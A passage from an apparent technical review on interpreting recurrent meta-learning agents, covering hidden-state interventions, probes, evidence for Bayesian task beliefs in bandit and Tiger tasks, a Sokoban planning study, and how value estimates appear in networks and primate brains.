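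The choice of input sequences also affects the results. Mikulik and colleagues used sequences from the trained network, while Kuo and colleagues used sequences from the ideal agent, which they consider a stricter test. In both cases, a policy that settles on one arm rarely visits some histories, and a match on common histories is weak evidence of a match on rare ones. The method also requires computing the ideal agent, which isn't feasible for most large tasks.

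### Changing the hidden state

Decoding and simulation usually don't alter the network while it runs. The exception is the translated state that Mikulik and colleagues inserted to measure an output. An intervention changes the hidden state and compares the network's behaviour with a prediction made beforehand. In the two-armed problem, those predictions can be exact.

Researchers can swap hidden states between episodes. Suppose the left arm leads by 4 after ten pulls in one episode, and the right arm leads by 4 after ten pulls in another. Copying the second state into the first episode should make the network choose the right arm. But if the researcher copies the entire state, including the separate cell state of an LSTM, this result is guaranteed, because the network has no other memory and must respond from then on as it would have in the second episode. The swap shows that the choice depends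 on memory, but not what that memory contains.

Better comparisons use histories that differ in detail but justify the same belief. For example, two payouts and a miss on the left give left a lead of 1, and so do two misses and a payout on the right. If the network acts only on the belief, swapping the hidden states from these two histories should not change its behaviour on the next pull or later. The researcher can also swap only the part of the state that a probe associates with the belief. The outcome is then informative because a change in behaviour is no longer guaranteed.

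A second method moves the state along a probe's direction. If a linear probe with weights $w$ reads the tally, then

$$h' = h + k\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

raises its reading by exactly $k$. Take a network that is pulling left with a lead of 1, and add 2. Its next choice shouldn't change, since left was already ahead. But after two misses on the left it should stay there, whereas without the intervention it would have switched. A push that merely favoured left on the next pull wouldn't produce this delayed effect, so the test helps to separate a belief from a plan to act. A random direction of the same length serves as the control, because any large enough disturbance may alter behaviour.

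Erasing a direction tests whether the network needs the information there:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h + c)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

The edit sets the probe's reading to 0, a tie. If the researcher makes this edit before every update, only the latest result can affect the reading. The network should then repeat its choice after a reward and switch after a miss, earning about 68 rewards per 100 pulls instead of 79. If it earns only 50, the edit has probably damaged something else. If it still earns 79, the network either doesn't use that direction or holds a second copy of the tally elsewhere.

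An intervention can give misleading results for several reasons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, warns that a transplanted activation may be incompatible with its new context and that redundant circuits may hide an effect. It recommends swapping unrelated states as a control. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that the states of trained recurrent policies settle into repeating cycles and return to them after a disturbance, so a single edit to the hidden state may fade before it affects a choice.

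A variable can also be easy to decode from activations where edits have little effect. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a nonlinear probe predicted how decisive an agent's choice would be, with a rank correlation of 0.77. When the researchers edited the same activations by adding a direction associated with a target action, they redirected the choice in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as with a random direction. Replacing the full set of activations over 12 words or word fragments redirected it in 20.8 per cent. This is a reason for caution more than a refutation, because the probe predicted how decisive the choice was, while the edits tried to change which action the agent chose.

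An edit that changes a model's answer may not show that the model computes the answer from the edited variable. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes this distinction and recommends comparing the edited activations with those the model produces on its own when the variable actually has the new value.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) comes close to an ideal test for beliefs. The study trained transformers, which have no recurrent hidden state, to predict sequences produced by interacting agents. It replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief about one agent with the corresponding part from a different sequence, then compared the model's predictions with those that Bayes' rule gives for the new combination of beliefs. The controls included an edit that changed nothing and a swap from an unrelated sequence. The study also blended old and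 new beliefs in varying proportions, and concluded that the model had learned how predictions depend on beliefs rather than memorised particular cases.

### The few interventions on meta-trained agents

There is little comparable work on recurrent meta-learners. Alver and Precup trained a second agent whose hidden state they reset after each pull of a bandit, and told it from the second pull onwards which task it faced. It did about as well as the ordinary agent, and a similar pair of agents matched each other in a corridor with a goal at one end or the other. Alver and Precup infer that the ordinary agent's hidden state carries a belief about the task. But the second agent is a different network with different training, so the result shows that knowing the task would be enough to produce the behaviour, not what the ordinary agent's hidden state stores. The bandit and the corridor were also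 deterministic, so one informative result identified the task and the agents never needed an intermediate belief.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) intervene more directly in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*. Their agent adapts to new tasks with frozen weights, but it is a transformer that passes a short summary of its experience from one stretch of 32 steps to the next. Clearing the summary, or blocking the policy's access to it, removed its benefit. Replacing it with the summary from another task steered the agent's behaviour towards that task. So the agent uses task-specific content in its memory. That content might be a belief, a record of useful events or a plan, and swapping the whole summary can't show which.

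How the researcher scores a change also matters. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) gave robot policies two different memories and kept their other inputs identical. In one task, the robot had to return a block to the tray it came from. Changing the memory changed the robot's movement in all 64 pairs of histories, but only 20 pairs led to the correct tray under both memories in every repetition. In another task, the same policy's movements always changed, but both memories led to the same choice. A researcher who measured only whether behaviour changed would have concluded that the policy used its memory properly in both tasks.

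The clearest demonstration of the full method on a recurrent agent concerns plans rather than beliefs. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. This agent was not meta-trained. It sees the whole board, so it has no hidden task to infer, and its recurrent state gives it time to compute.

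The network's activations form a grid that matches the board. For each square, Bush and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, or the direction in which it would next push a box off the square, with "never" as a possible answer in both cases. The smallest probes had 160 parameters and read only the activations at the square in question. They did far better than probes that received the raw board, so the network had computed something that a linear probe could not easily get from the board itself.

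The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. Normally the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step, and a direction vector that pointed along the long route until the agent had started on it. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length. The success rates over 200 levels of each type were:

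| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe (%) | Agent's route, random probe (%) | Box's route, trained probe (%) | Box's route, random probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors often worked too, which suggests that the plan does not explain the whole effect. Their success rate varied between probes, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points. The trained vectors still did much better in most cases, and they reliably produced a specific alternative solution, which damage to the network alone would be unlikely to do. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the plan decoded from the rest of the board also changed to fit the new route.

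The same method would also work on a recurrent meta-learner, with a belief in place of the plan, but the prediction would have to be different. A changed belief should affect the agent's route, as a changed plan should, and also how much new evidence the agent needs before it revises that belief.

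## Evidence that hidden states carry task beliefs

Most of the evidence for task beliefs in recurrent meta-learners comes from problems so small that researchers can calculate the correct belief after every step. Mikulik and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind, on fourteen tasks. Ten were prediction tasks, in which the network saw a series of random draws, such as coin tosses or Gaussian samples, and gave probabilities for the next one. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with payouts of 0 or 1 and two with Gaussian payouts. Every episode lasted 20 steps and had new hidden parameters, such as the bias of the coin. For each task, the researchers trained ten networks from different starting weights and compared them with the ideal Bayesian agent.

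### A good match in one direction

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agent, giving nearly the same probabilities on the prediction tasks and earning nearly the same reward on the bandits. In the episodes that Mikulik and colleagues plotted, the agreement lasted for 30 steps, although the networks had trained on only 20. The ten networks for each task differed early in training and then converged on the same behaviour, as expected if the outer loop works on samples of the Bayes-optimal problem.

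This behaviour depended on a long memory. The researchers also trained networks without recurrence, which saw only a fixed window of recent steps, and those with short windows did far worse. In some tasks a window as long as the episode almost closed the gap with the recurrent networks, while in others performance levelled off.

However, behaviour doesn't reveal how a network stores old evidence. Alver and Precup's two-task experiments have the same limit, even though their agents performed similarly. In the corridor, the agent that knew its task and the agent that had to infer it both averaged 15.5 steps to the goal over 20 training runs.

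Mikulik and colleagues therefore also compared internal states, using state-machine simulation. On almost every task, they could translate the trained network's states into the ideal agent's statistics with low error, and the ideal agent did about as well from the translated states as the network did from its own. When they translated the ideal agent's statistics into network states, the outputs sometimes differed by more than a negligible amount. They attribute these differences to the redundant detail that the networks store about their histories.

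The good match on the bandit tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because untrained networks often had equally low state errors there through the reservoir effect. A network that stored the raw record of its inputs and worked out the right arm from that record at every step would also pass both tests in this direction. Its states would translate well into the ideal agent's, and it would earn as much. Only the reverse translation could distinguish it from a network that tracks beliefs, and the trained networks matched less well in that direction.

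The comparison may also understate how much extra detail the networks kept, because it covered only the two to four directions along which each network's states varied most. After training, these directions accounted for 88 to 97 per cent of the variance, depending on the task. Any distinctions stored in the other directions would not have raised the state error.

The paper concludes that fully trained meta-learners and Bayes-optimal agents are computationally equivalent. It defines equivalence as requiring a good match in both directions. The results support the narrower claim that the networks hold enough information to reconstruct the ideal agent's belief and behave as if they use it.

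### High return from an untidy state

In those fourteen tasks the hidden facts stay fixed for the whole episode. Kuo and colleagues added tasks in which the facts change, or in which the agent has to give up reward to learn them:

- a standard two-armed bandit with 40 pulls per episode
- bandits with 300 pulls, in which each arm switches at random between two payout probabilities
- the Tiger problem, with sounds that indicate the correct side 80 or 70 per cent of the time, and a version in which the tiger also changes sides with probability 0.1 at every step
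- a six-pull version of the eleven-armed bandit described earlier, in which the "oracle" arm pays a tenth of the best arm's number, so that a payout of 0.3 means arm 3
- a cart on a track, which must work out from noisy rewards whether its goal is at +1 or −1.

The ordinary meta-learner had 256 recurrent units followed by a bottleneck layer of 4 to 16 units, through which all information passed to reach the policy. Its return was close to optimal on every task except the oracle bandit and the hardest version of Tiger, in which the tiger moved and the sounds were 70 per cent accurate.

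Kuo and colleagues compared it with a network of the same size that learned its memory by prediction. In this network the bottleneck specifies a probability distribution $q$ over a few hidden variables $m_t$, given the history $\tau_t$. Training adjusts the recurrent layer and the bottleneck to maximise, on average,

$$\log p(o_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(m_t \mid \tau_t)\,\big\|\,q(m_{t-1} \mid \tau_{t-1})\big)$$

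The first term is high when the hidden variables predict the next observation and reward well. The second is a penalty that grows as the new distribution moves away from the previous one, with $\beta$ set to 0.01. Together they favour a summary that changes only when new evidence improves its predictions, roughly as a Bayesian belief does. A separate small network takes the bottleneck as input and learns the policy by reinforcement learning. Its gradients stop at the bottleneck, so training on return does not change the memory.

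The clearest differences appeared when the researchers translated the ideal agent's beliefs into network states. A high error here means that the network's state varies in ways the belief doesn't explain. The table gives the average errors, multiplied by 100:

| Task | Ordinary network, bottleneck | Predictive network, bottleneck | Ordinary network, recurrent layer | Predictive network, recurrent layer |
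|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.38 | 0.81 | 11.43 | 21.37 |
| Changing bandit, two similar arms | 2.38 | 1.09 | 10.26 | 4.86 |
| Tiger, 80% accurate sounds | 8.04 | 2.92 | 24.95 | 28.31 |
| Moving tiger, 70% accurate sounds | 7.10 | 2.30 | 35.44 | 20.65 |
| Oracle bandit | 51.29 | 2.33 | 53.72 | 39.33 |
| Cart | 30.51 | 13.16 | 36.02 | 32.78 |

On the two-armed bandit, the ordinary network earned close to the optimal return even though its bottleneck's error was more than six times that of the predictive network. Results on the cart were similar. So an agent can act almost perfectly without encoding a compact belief in either of the layers the researchers examined.

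However, the ordinary network also stored the belief, along with other information. Mapping in the opposite direction, from network to ideal agent, gave errors of 0.04 to 0.09 for the ordinary network's bottleneck on three of the four Tiger versions, compared with 0.10 to 0.31 for the predictive network's. A flexible decoder could recover the belief from the ordinary network at least as well as from the predictive one.

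To compare outputs, Kuo and colleagues also ran the network's policy from states translated from the ideal agent's beliefs. With a moving tiger and 80 per cent accurate sounds, the resulting difference in return was almost the same for the ordinary network (2.01, again multiplied by 100) as for the predictive one (1.99). The ordinary network could therefore choose well from a state built from the belief alone, without the other details of the episode. This test is the closest these simulation studies come to editing a belief, and its result suggests that the policy responds to the belief in the state.

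Training the network to predict brought the bottleneck closer to the ideal agent's belief, but did much less for the recurrent layer. On the two-armed bandit, the predictive network's recurrent layer was further from that belief than the ordinary network's. The bottleneck may therefore discard detail that the recurrent layer still keeps. The errors also depend on the scale of the network's activations, so a layer whose activations vary less can have a lower error for that reason alone, unless the researcher puts the states on a common scale.

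### When the network has the answer and doesn't use it

The oracle bandit was the only task where the ordinary network's representation and return were both very poor. The network learned to pull the oracle arm first but then did not consistently use the information it gave.

Decoding the correct belief from the ordinary network's recurrent layer gave an average error of 0.51, though this varied widely between training runs. Decoding it from the bottleneck, the layer that drives the policy, gave an error of 6.45. These errors suggest that in many runs the recurrent layer still held the correct belief, but that much of this information never reached the bottleneck. A probe on the recurrent layer could therefore have decoded a good task belief from an agent that was choosing the wrong arms.

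The task is difficult partly because of the form of the clue. Clues for neighbouring arms differ by only 0.1, on an input that also carries payouts of 1 and 5, and the network has to use that small difference to choose among ten arms. Until it can do so, pulling the oracle arm only reduces its reward, so training on return does little to encourage a precise representation of the clue. Training on prediction encourages one more directly, because the network can use the clue to predict each arm's payout. The predictive network learned the optimal policy, and both state errors for its bottleneck were low.

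Kuo and colleagues tested which parts of their design were responsible. Also training the memory with the policy's gradients brought no consistent improvement, so they attribute most of the gain to prediction. But prediction alone was not enough. Without the penalty term, the error in decoding the belief from the bottleneck on the oracle bandit rose from 0.08 to about 24. The network also failed when the bottleneck had only one or two dimensions, but errors stayed low at larger widths, up to 32.

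They also tested whether a tidier belief helps on unfamiliar tasks. They trained both networks on the moving tiger with sounds that were 70 per cent accurate, then raised the accuracy to 80 per cent and tested them without further training. The predictive network averaged a return of −15.94, close to optimal, and the ordinary network averaged −25.56.

Another possible explanation for this gap is that the ordinary network had a weaker policy before the test, since it had already fallen short of the optimal return on its training task. The test may also have rewarded caution. Each listening step gives a reward of −1, and these episodes lasted 30 to 40 steps. If the returns are discounted as they were in training, an agent that only listened would score between about −16 and −17. In that case, the predictive network gained almost nothing from opening doors, the ordinary network lost reward by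 opening them at the wrong times, and the test measured caution as much as the quality of a belief.

A second test allowed further training. The networks first learned oracle bandits in which the best arm was always one of arms 1 to 5, then trained on bandits in which it was one of arms 6 to 10. The predictive network learned the new set significantly faster.

### What training keeps and what it drops

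The ordinary networks earned high returns from untidy states, but other work has found that return rises with the amount of belief information in the hidden state. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) measured this information directly in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. Their networks, which were not meta-learners, learned to predict the return from each available action and took the action with the highest prediction. The networks received observations and their own past actions, but parts of the environment's state were hidden from them. A hidden task is a special case of this problem, so the results are indirectly relevant here.

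The researchers used two sets of environments, known as T-Maze and Mountain Hike. In the mazes they computed the belief exactly with Bayes' rule. Mountain Hike has continuous states, so there they approximated the belief with a cloud of sampled states. They compared five types of recurrent unit, and at intervals during training they estimated the mutual information between the hidden state $h$ and the belief $b$:

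$$I(h; b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(h, b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}\right]$$

The mutual information between the hidden state and the belief is zero if the two are independent, and it grows as they become more dependent. Over training, it rose for beliefs that mattered for control and fell for the others. Agents whose recurrent units reached higher mutual information also earned more reward.

These findings are compatible with the untidy states that Kuo and colleagues found. Mutual information does not depend on how the network encodes the belief, so any reversible transformation of the hidden state would leave it unchanged, and adding irrelevant detail would not lower it. State-machine simulation, however, is sensitive to such detail. The two sets of results are consistent if return depends much more on whether the network has the information than on how neatly it stores it.

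The changes over training are also useful because they can show an effect of training, which a single decoding score from a finished network can't establish. The belief is a function of the network's inputs, so an untrained network with a perfect trace of those inputs would already have the maximum possible mutual information with the belief, and training could not increase it. In practice a random network's trace fades, and Lambrechts and colleagues estimated mutual information with a second neural network that gives only a lower bound. A rise in the estimate could therefore mean that training preserves relevant evidence for longer, or that it puts the evidence into a form that the second network can extract more easily.

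The loss of irrelevant information is harder to explain as a leftover trace. It also qualifies the point that maximising return gives a network no reason to discard unnecessary detail, because a network has limited capacity and storing useful evidence may displace the rest. An entire irrelevant variable may also take up more capacity than the order of two coin tosses, which would explain why networks drop the variable but often keep the order.

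### How new evidence moves the state

A belief should also change by the right amount when evidence arrives. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a recurrent meta-learner of 48 GRU units. In each episode, the network faced two or three items of unknown value. At every step it could either take a noisy reading of one item's value or choose an item and end the episode. Readings carried a small penalty, and switching to another item carried a larger one. The task models how people look back and forth between snacks before choosing one, and each reading represents a step of thought.

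The item values came from a Gaussian distribution with a mean near 0 and a standard deviation of 4.33. The noise in each reading had a standard deviation of 7. After $n$ readings of an item, the ideal estimate $\mu_n$ moves part of the way towards the latest reading $x_n$:

$$\mu_n = \mu_{n-1} + k_n\,(x_n - \mu_{n-1}), \qquad k_n = \frac{1/7^2}{1/4.33^2 + n/7^2}$$

The first reading moves the estimate 28 per cent of the way toward its own value, the second 22 per cent and the tenth only 8 per cent. The denominator of $k_n$ is the precision of the belief (how certain the estimate is), and it grows by the same amount with every reading.

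Chen and colleagues fitted linear decoders to the hidden states and recovered both the means and the precisions with near-perfect accuracy. They used five-fold cross-validation, which scores each decoder on data left out of its fitting, and averaged over five trained networks. The mean is better evidence than the precision. The precision is a fixed number plus a multiple of the count of readings, so a linear decoder can recover it from any network that counts its readings. The mean involves a division, like the expected payout of an independent arm, so recovering it with a linear decoder suggests that the network has done some of the calculation itself.

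Chen and colleagues report a baseline decoder fitted to shuffled labels. Their main text and methods don't describe applying the same decoder to an untrained network or to the raw history. The decoding result therefore rules out chance, but it doesn't show that training produced the representation. This gap would be more serious if the decoder were flexible.

The layout of the hidden states is further evidence. The states varied mainly along two directions, each of which followed the estimated value of one item, while a third direction followed which item the network was currently reading. This third variable is not part of the belief about values, but the network needs it because switching items carries a larger penalty than staying on the same one. Steps along the value directions became shorter as readings accumulated, as the formula requires. Reading the left item and then the right left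 the network in about the same state as reading them in the opposite order.

The hidden state ends up in only about the same place when the order of the readings changes. The paper describes "a certain degree of invariance" to order, whereas an ideal belief about the values would not depend on order at all. These plots also use noise-free readings, each equal to the item's true value. This makes the structure easier to see, but the network never received such clean evidence in training.

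In a related task, Chen and colleagues found that the direction encoding an item's value in the hidden state can change during an episode. The network read one item twice and then the other item twice. When it read the second item, the first item's value rotated to a new direction, and the second item's value was encoded close to the first item's old direction. Recordings from the macaque orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region involved in evaluating options, showed a similar rotation. A probe fitted at one moment could therefore decode the wrong item's value a few steps later, and an edit along the probe's direction could change the wrong belief.

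### Pushing on a belief-like signal

The most direct evidence that changing such a signal changes behaviour comes from networks that learned by imitation. Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025), in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, studied a task with two options that paid out 70 and 30 per cent of the time. The options swapped payout rates once per block, at an unpredictable trial near the middle. The researchers compared 40 trained recurrent networks with recordings from two monkeys over eight sessions, each with 573 to 1,023 neurons.

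In both the animals and the networks, regression identified a direction of activity that encoded the probability of a reversal. A missed reward generally moved activity up along this direction on the next trial, and a reward moved it down. Adding up these typical changes predicted the activity in later trials well. Activity also shifted within a trial as the animal or network responded to the cue and made its choice. The values for different trials kept their order during these shifts, which preserved the information about reversal probability.

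Kim and colleagues then pushed the networks' activity along this direction, against it or in a random direction for 50 milliseconds just before a choice. The networks switched options earlier when pushed along it and later when pushed against it. Stronger pushes had larger effects, and pushes in random directions had significantly smaller ones. A push one or two trials before the expected switch could also change its timing, which suggests that the push altered stored evidence and not just the next choice.

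The signal that Kim and colleagues measured seems closer to the probability that now is the time to switch than to a belief about which option is better. The activity peaked on the trial at which the animal or network switched, then fell whether or not that trial brought a reward. A belief about which option is better should instead stay confident after the switch, as more rewards confirm it. The measured signal could be computed from a task belief, but it is also close to the decision itself, so it is less surprising that perturbing it changes the decision.

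The training is a larger obstacle to applying the result to recurrent meta-learners. Kim and colleagues fed each network's choices and outcomes into a Bayesian model, which estimated when the reward rates had swapped. They then trained the network to switch its choice a few trials after that estimate. The networks received input about whether each choice was rewarded, but they were not trained to maximise reward. A network trained to copy decisions based on Bayesian inference would be expected to contain a signal related to that inference. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that animals probably learn such tasks from reward, and point to earlier networks that matched an ideal observer on a similar task without being trained to imitate one.

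*eLife*'s assessment, published with the paper, called the findings valuable but the evidence incomplete, because of problems with how the networks were trained and how their dynamics were analyzed. The evidence from the monkeys is also only correlational, because the researchers relied on natural variation between trials and did not disturb the animals' neurons. They found that on the trial before a switch, higher reversal activity was associated with lower activity for the current choice.

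### How far the studies agree

There is good evidence that hidden states contain the information in a task belief. Researchers have recovered this information from several kinds of recurrent network, using both linear and more flexible decoders. The changes that Lambrechts and colleagues measured over training would also be hard to explain if hidden states only recorded the inputs. The evidence that recurrent meta-learners act on this information is weaker. It comes mainly from their near-optimal behaviour and from the work of Kuo and colleagues, who passed translated states to the policy.

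Much less evidence supports a compact belief that a researcher could isolate and read. Networks trained on return often mix the belief with the order of events and other unneeded details, and the direction that encodes a value can change within an episode. High return is good evidence that a network has the information its task requires, but it doesn't guarantee that the belief is separate from other information. The predictive networks had cleaner beliefs because their training objective included more than return.

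## Value estimates in the hidden state

An agent can play the two-armed bandit well by pulling whichever arm leads in the tally, without predicting how much reward it will get. Researchers have nevertheless found such predictions, called value estimates, in recurrent networks and in the brains of animals that learn similar tasks. They have reported at least three different quantities, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

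### Three quantities called value

Training fits the value head to the returns the network actually received, so its output predicts how well the network will do with its current policy, mistakes included.

Fitted action values come from outside the network. An experimenter records the choices of an animal or a network and fits a simple learning model to them. In the most common model, Q-learning, each arm $a$ has a value $Q_a$ that moves towards every payout $r$ from that arm:

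$$Q_a \leftarrow Q_a + \alpha\,(r - Q_a)$$

The experimenter finds the learning rate $\alpha$ that best reproduces the agent's choices, computes $Q_a$ for every pull, and then looks for these values in the recorded activity. The model can fit the choices well even if the agent doesn't compute such values.

The Bayes-adaptive value is the highest return that any agent could expect, given its task belief and the time left. It is a property of the problem. For a bandit with $k$ pulls left,

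$$V_k(b) = \max_a \sum_r p(r \mid b, a)\,\big[\,r + V_{k-1}(b')\,\big]$$

where $b'$ is the updated belief after payout $r$ from arm $a$, and $V_0 = 0$.

With one pull left in the two-armed problem, the expected reward is 0.5 at a belief of 0.5 and 0.68 at a belief of 0.8. With two pulls left and a belief of 0.5, the next pull earns 0.5 on average. Whatever the result, the agent will then assign probability 0.8 to one of the arms being the better one, so the last pull earns 0.68 on average and the total is 1.18. Pulling the same arm twice regardless of the first result would earn only 1 on average, so the information from the first pull is worth 0.18.

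| Pulls left | Value at belief 0.5 | Return from repeating one arm | Value at belief 0.8 | Return from repeating left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 1.50 | 2.10 | 2.04 |

At a belief of 0.8 with two pulls left, information has no value. A miss on the left arm would bring the belief back to 0.5, where the agent has no reason to prefer either arm, so no result can improve its last choice. With three pulls left, information has value because two misses in a row would make the right arm the better choice.

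The formula accounts for information through the value of the next belief, with no separate bonus. Both arms in this problem are equally informative, so information raises their values by the same amount and doesn't affect the choice. In the eleven-armed bandit described earlier, information makes the informative arm the better first choice. With five pulls left, starting with that arm has a Bayes-adaptive value of 20.55 (0.55 immediately, then four payouts of 5), compared with about 17.4 for starting with an ordinary arm. A Q-learning model fitted to the same choices could not explain why the network starts with the informative arm, because it would move that arm's value towards the arm's own payouts, which never exceed 1.

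A well-trained value head should approximate the Bayes-adaptive value, because the average return of training episodes that share a history is weighted by the correct belief over tasks. If the policy is suboptimal, the value head will predict a correspondingly lower return.

### What a trained value head guarantees

The value head is usually a linear layer:

$$v_\theta(h_t) = w_v \cdot h_t + c$$

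Training reduces the squared error of the value head's prediction of expected return. If the policy and the value head share a recurrent core, as in the networks of Wang and colleagues, the gradient of that error also changes the recurrent weights. The outer loop therefore pushes the network to arrange its hidden states so that a weighted sum of activations gives the value. A researcher who later fits a linear probe for expected return is looking for a direction that training created and the value head's weights already specify. Finding it confirms that training worked, but doesn't show that a network develops value estimates just by learning to choose actions.

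Finding a value estimate in the hidden state also doesn't show that the policy uses it. The policy layer has its own weights, so deleting the value head from a frozen network leaves every choice unchanged. Activity along $w_v$ could still affect choices, either directly through the policy layer or by altering later hidden states. Intervening along that direction would show whether it does.

The policy's network loses this guarantee when the critic is a separate network. Duan and colleagues used a separate critic in their bandit experiments. *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* (Song, Yang and Wang, 2017) uses a related design, in which a decision network chooses actions and a second recurrent network predicts reward from the decision network's activity and choices. The error in those predictions trains only the second network.

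A value head can also affect what else the hidden state contains. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained networks of 50 GRU units on a stream of odours and rewards. The networks had no policy and learned only to predict future reward through a linear readout. In one task, a reward followed the odour after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds, except on the 10 per cent of trials that had no reward. The longer the wait, the more likely it was that no reward would come.

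The correct belief in this task covers 25 possible states, while the value is a single number. A linear probe explained 67 per cent of the variance in the belief after training and 41 per cent before. In a version where every trial brought a reward, it explained 61 per cent after training and 38 per cent before. The networks therefore represented much more of the belief after being trained on value than they did at the start.

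In another of their tasks, which is closer to meta-learning, rewards were small or large for five trials at a time, and the network had to infer the current size from the rewards it received. Between trials, a trained network's activity settled in one of two separate regions, depending on the reward size. The two regions stayed distinct over the waiting times used in training, but if no input arrived for long enough, the activity drifted back to a single resting point.

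These results complicate the search for both beliefs and values. In a recurrent meta-learner with a shared value head, the hidden state may carry some belief information because it helps predict return rather than because the policy needs it. Comparing the network with one trained without the value head would help separate the influence of value prediction from that of the policy.

A network can also predict value without encoding the full belief. Hennig and colleagues found that two recurrent units were enough for accurate values in the task with missing rewards, although the states of such small networks contained much less information about the belief. They also found that networks with random recurrent weights and a trained linear readout predicted value nearly as well as fully trained ones, provided the random weights had a suitable scale.

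A successful linear probe for value needs an untrained network as a control, just as a probe for beliefs does. Training most clearly affected timing. The network has to remember an odour for up to 14 time steps, until the latest possible reward, but it has to remember a reward for only about 10, the shortest wait before the next odour. Every fully trained network took longer to return to rest after an odour than after a reward, and the untrained networks did not show this pattern.

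### Value without a critic

Finding value in a network that nobody had trained to predict it would be more informative, though this depends on which quantity is decoded. In the two-armed problem, the difference between the arms' expected payouts is $0.6\,(2b-1)$, which rises with the tally, so any network that keeps the tally also encodes this difference in some form.

State value, the value of the whole situation, depends on the size of the lead but not its direction, so it is the same when left leads by 1 as when right does. A weighted sum can't produce it from the tally alone, and it isn't needed to choose an arm, since the direction of the lead is enough for that. If a linear probe could read state value from a network trained without a critic, but not from the same network before training, then training for reward alone would have produced a prediction of reward that the choice of arm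 doesn't require.

Song and colleagues trained a network to judge which of two noisy inputs was stronger. Activity in the decision network followed the evidence for one side over the other, while the predicted reward again rose as the evidence grew stronger in either direction. They argue that a policy implicitly contains information about value, and that their value network makes it explicit. However, the value network is recurrent and nonlinear, so it could convert the signed evidence into expected reward itself, and its success doesn't show that the decision network had already done so. They also report that networks sometimes learned without a value network, though much less reliably, so the experiment with no critic is feasible.

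A better test uses a task in which good choices depend on expected reward. In one experiment, Song and colleagues offered the network a sure reward on a random half of the trials, after the evidence had disappeared. The sure reward was worth 0.7 of the reward for a correct judgement. The network took it more often when the evidence had been weak or brief. When the network declined the offer, its judgements were more accurate than on trials without one, so it was responding to more than the average difficulty of the stimulus. Value-prediction errors did not train the decision network's weights, although the predictions served as the baseline for its policy updates. Training the network to choose well therefore seems to have been enough to produce a signal equivalent to confidence.

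With a fixed reward, expected reward is confidence multiplied by a constant, so a belief could explain this behaviour without a separate value. Changing the size of the reward would separate the two. Suppose a researcher trained a network on two-armed bandits that offer a sure payment of 0.7 before the last pull, and some episodes announced that the arms pay double. In ordinary episodes, the network should take the payment when one arm leads by 1, because that arm is worth 0.68, and refuse it when the lead is 2 and the arm is worth 0.76. In double episodes, it should refuse at both leads. The belief at a given lead is the same in both kinds of episode, so doubling the payouts should change the reading along a direction that encodes value but not along one that encodes the belief. Adding 0.05 to the value reading at a lead of 1 in an ordinary episode should make the network refuse the payment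 without changing which arm it then pulls.

Value could also affect how firmly a network sticks to a choice. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, studied a "restless" bandit, in which the payouts of four arms drift over 300 pulls. They trained 24 network designs, some with a value output and some without, and analysed the one that performed best. It used LSTM units with noise in their computations and did about as well as 31 human players.

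The network's hidden states formed separate clusters for the different arms. Exploratory choices occurred when state value was low and coincided with a disruption of the activity that normally predicted the coming choice. Tuzsus and colleagues compare this pattern to a rule of staying after a win and shifting after a loss. They also fitted learning models to the choices and found that people tended to favour arms whose payouts were uncertain, while the networks did not. The networks switched arms on 14.5 per cent of pulls, against 31.5 per cent for people.

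The networks therefore seem to have explored because their current prospects were poor, and there is little sign that they sought out information. This isn't a general limit of recurrent meta-learners, since the network of Wang and colleagues learned to give up reward for information in the eleven-armed bandit. It is also unclear whether low value caused the disruption, because a run of poor payouts could separately lower the value and weaken the choice signal. Testing this would require an edit along the value direction. The hidden-unit analysis covered only one design, so it can't show how a value output affects the result.

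### How unrelated activity can look like value

Neuroscientists began searching for fitted action values earlier, and their work led to a serious statistical dispute. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, challenged the evidence that neurons in the striatum, a deep brain region involved in learning from reward, encode the values of actions.

Their first objection is that two unrelated series often appear correlated when each rises and falls only a few times in a session. Action values drift over tens of trials as an animal learns, and the firing of many neurons also drifts, possibly for reasons unrelated to the task. The usual significance test treats every trial as independent evidence, so it greatly understates how often such correlations arise by chance.

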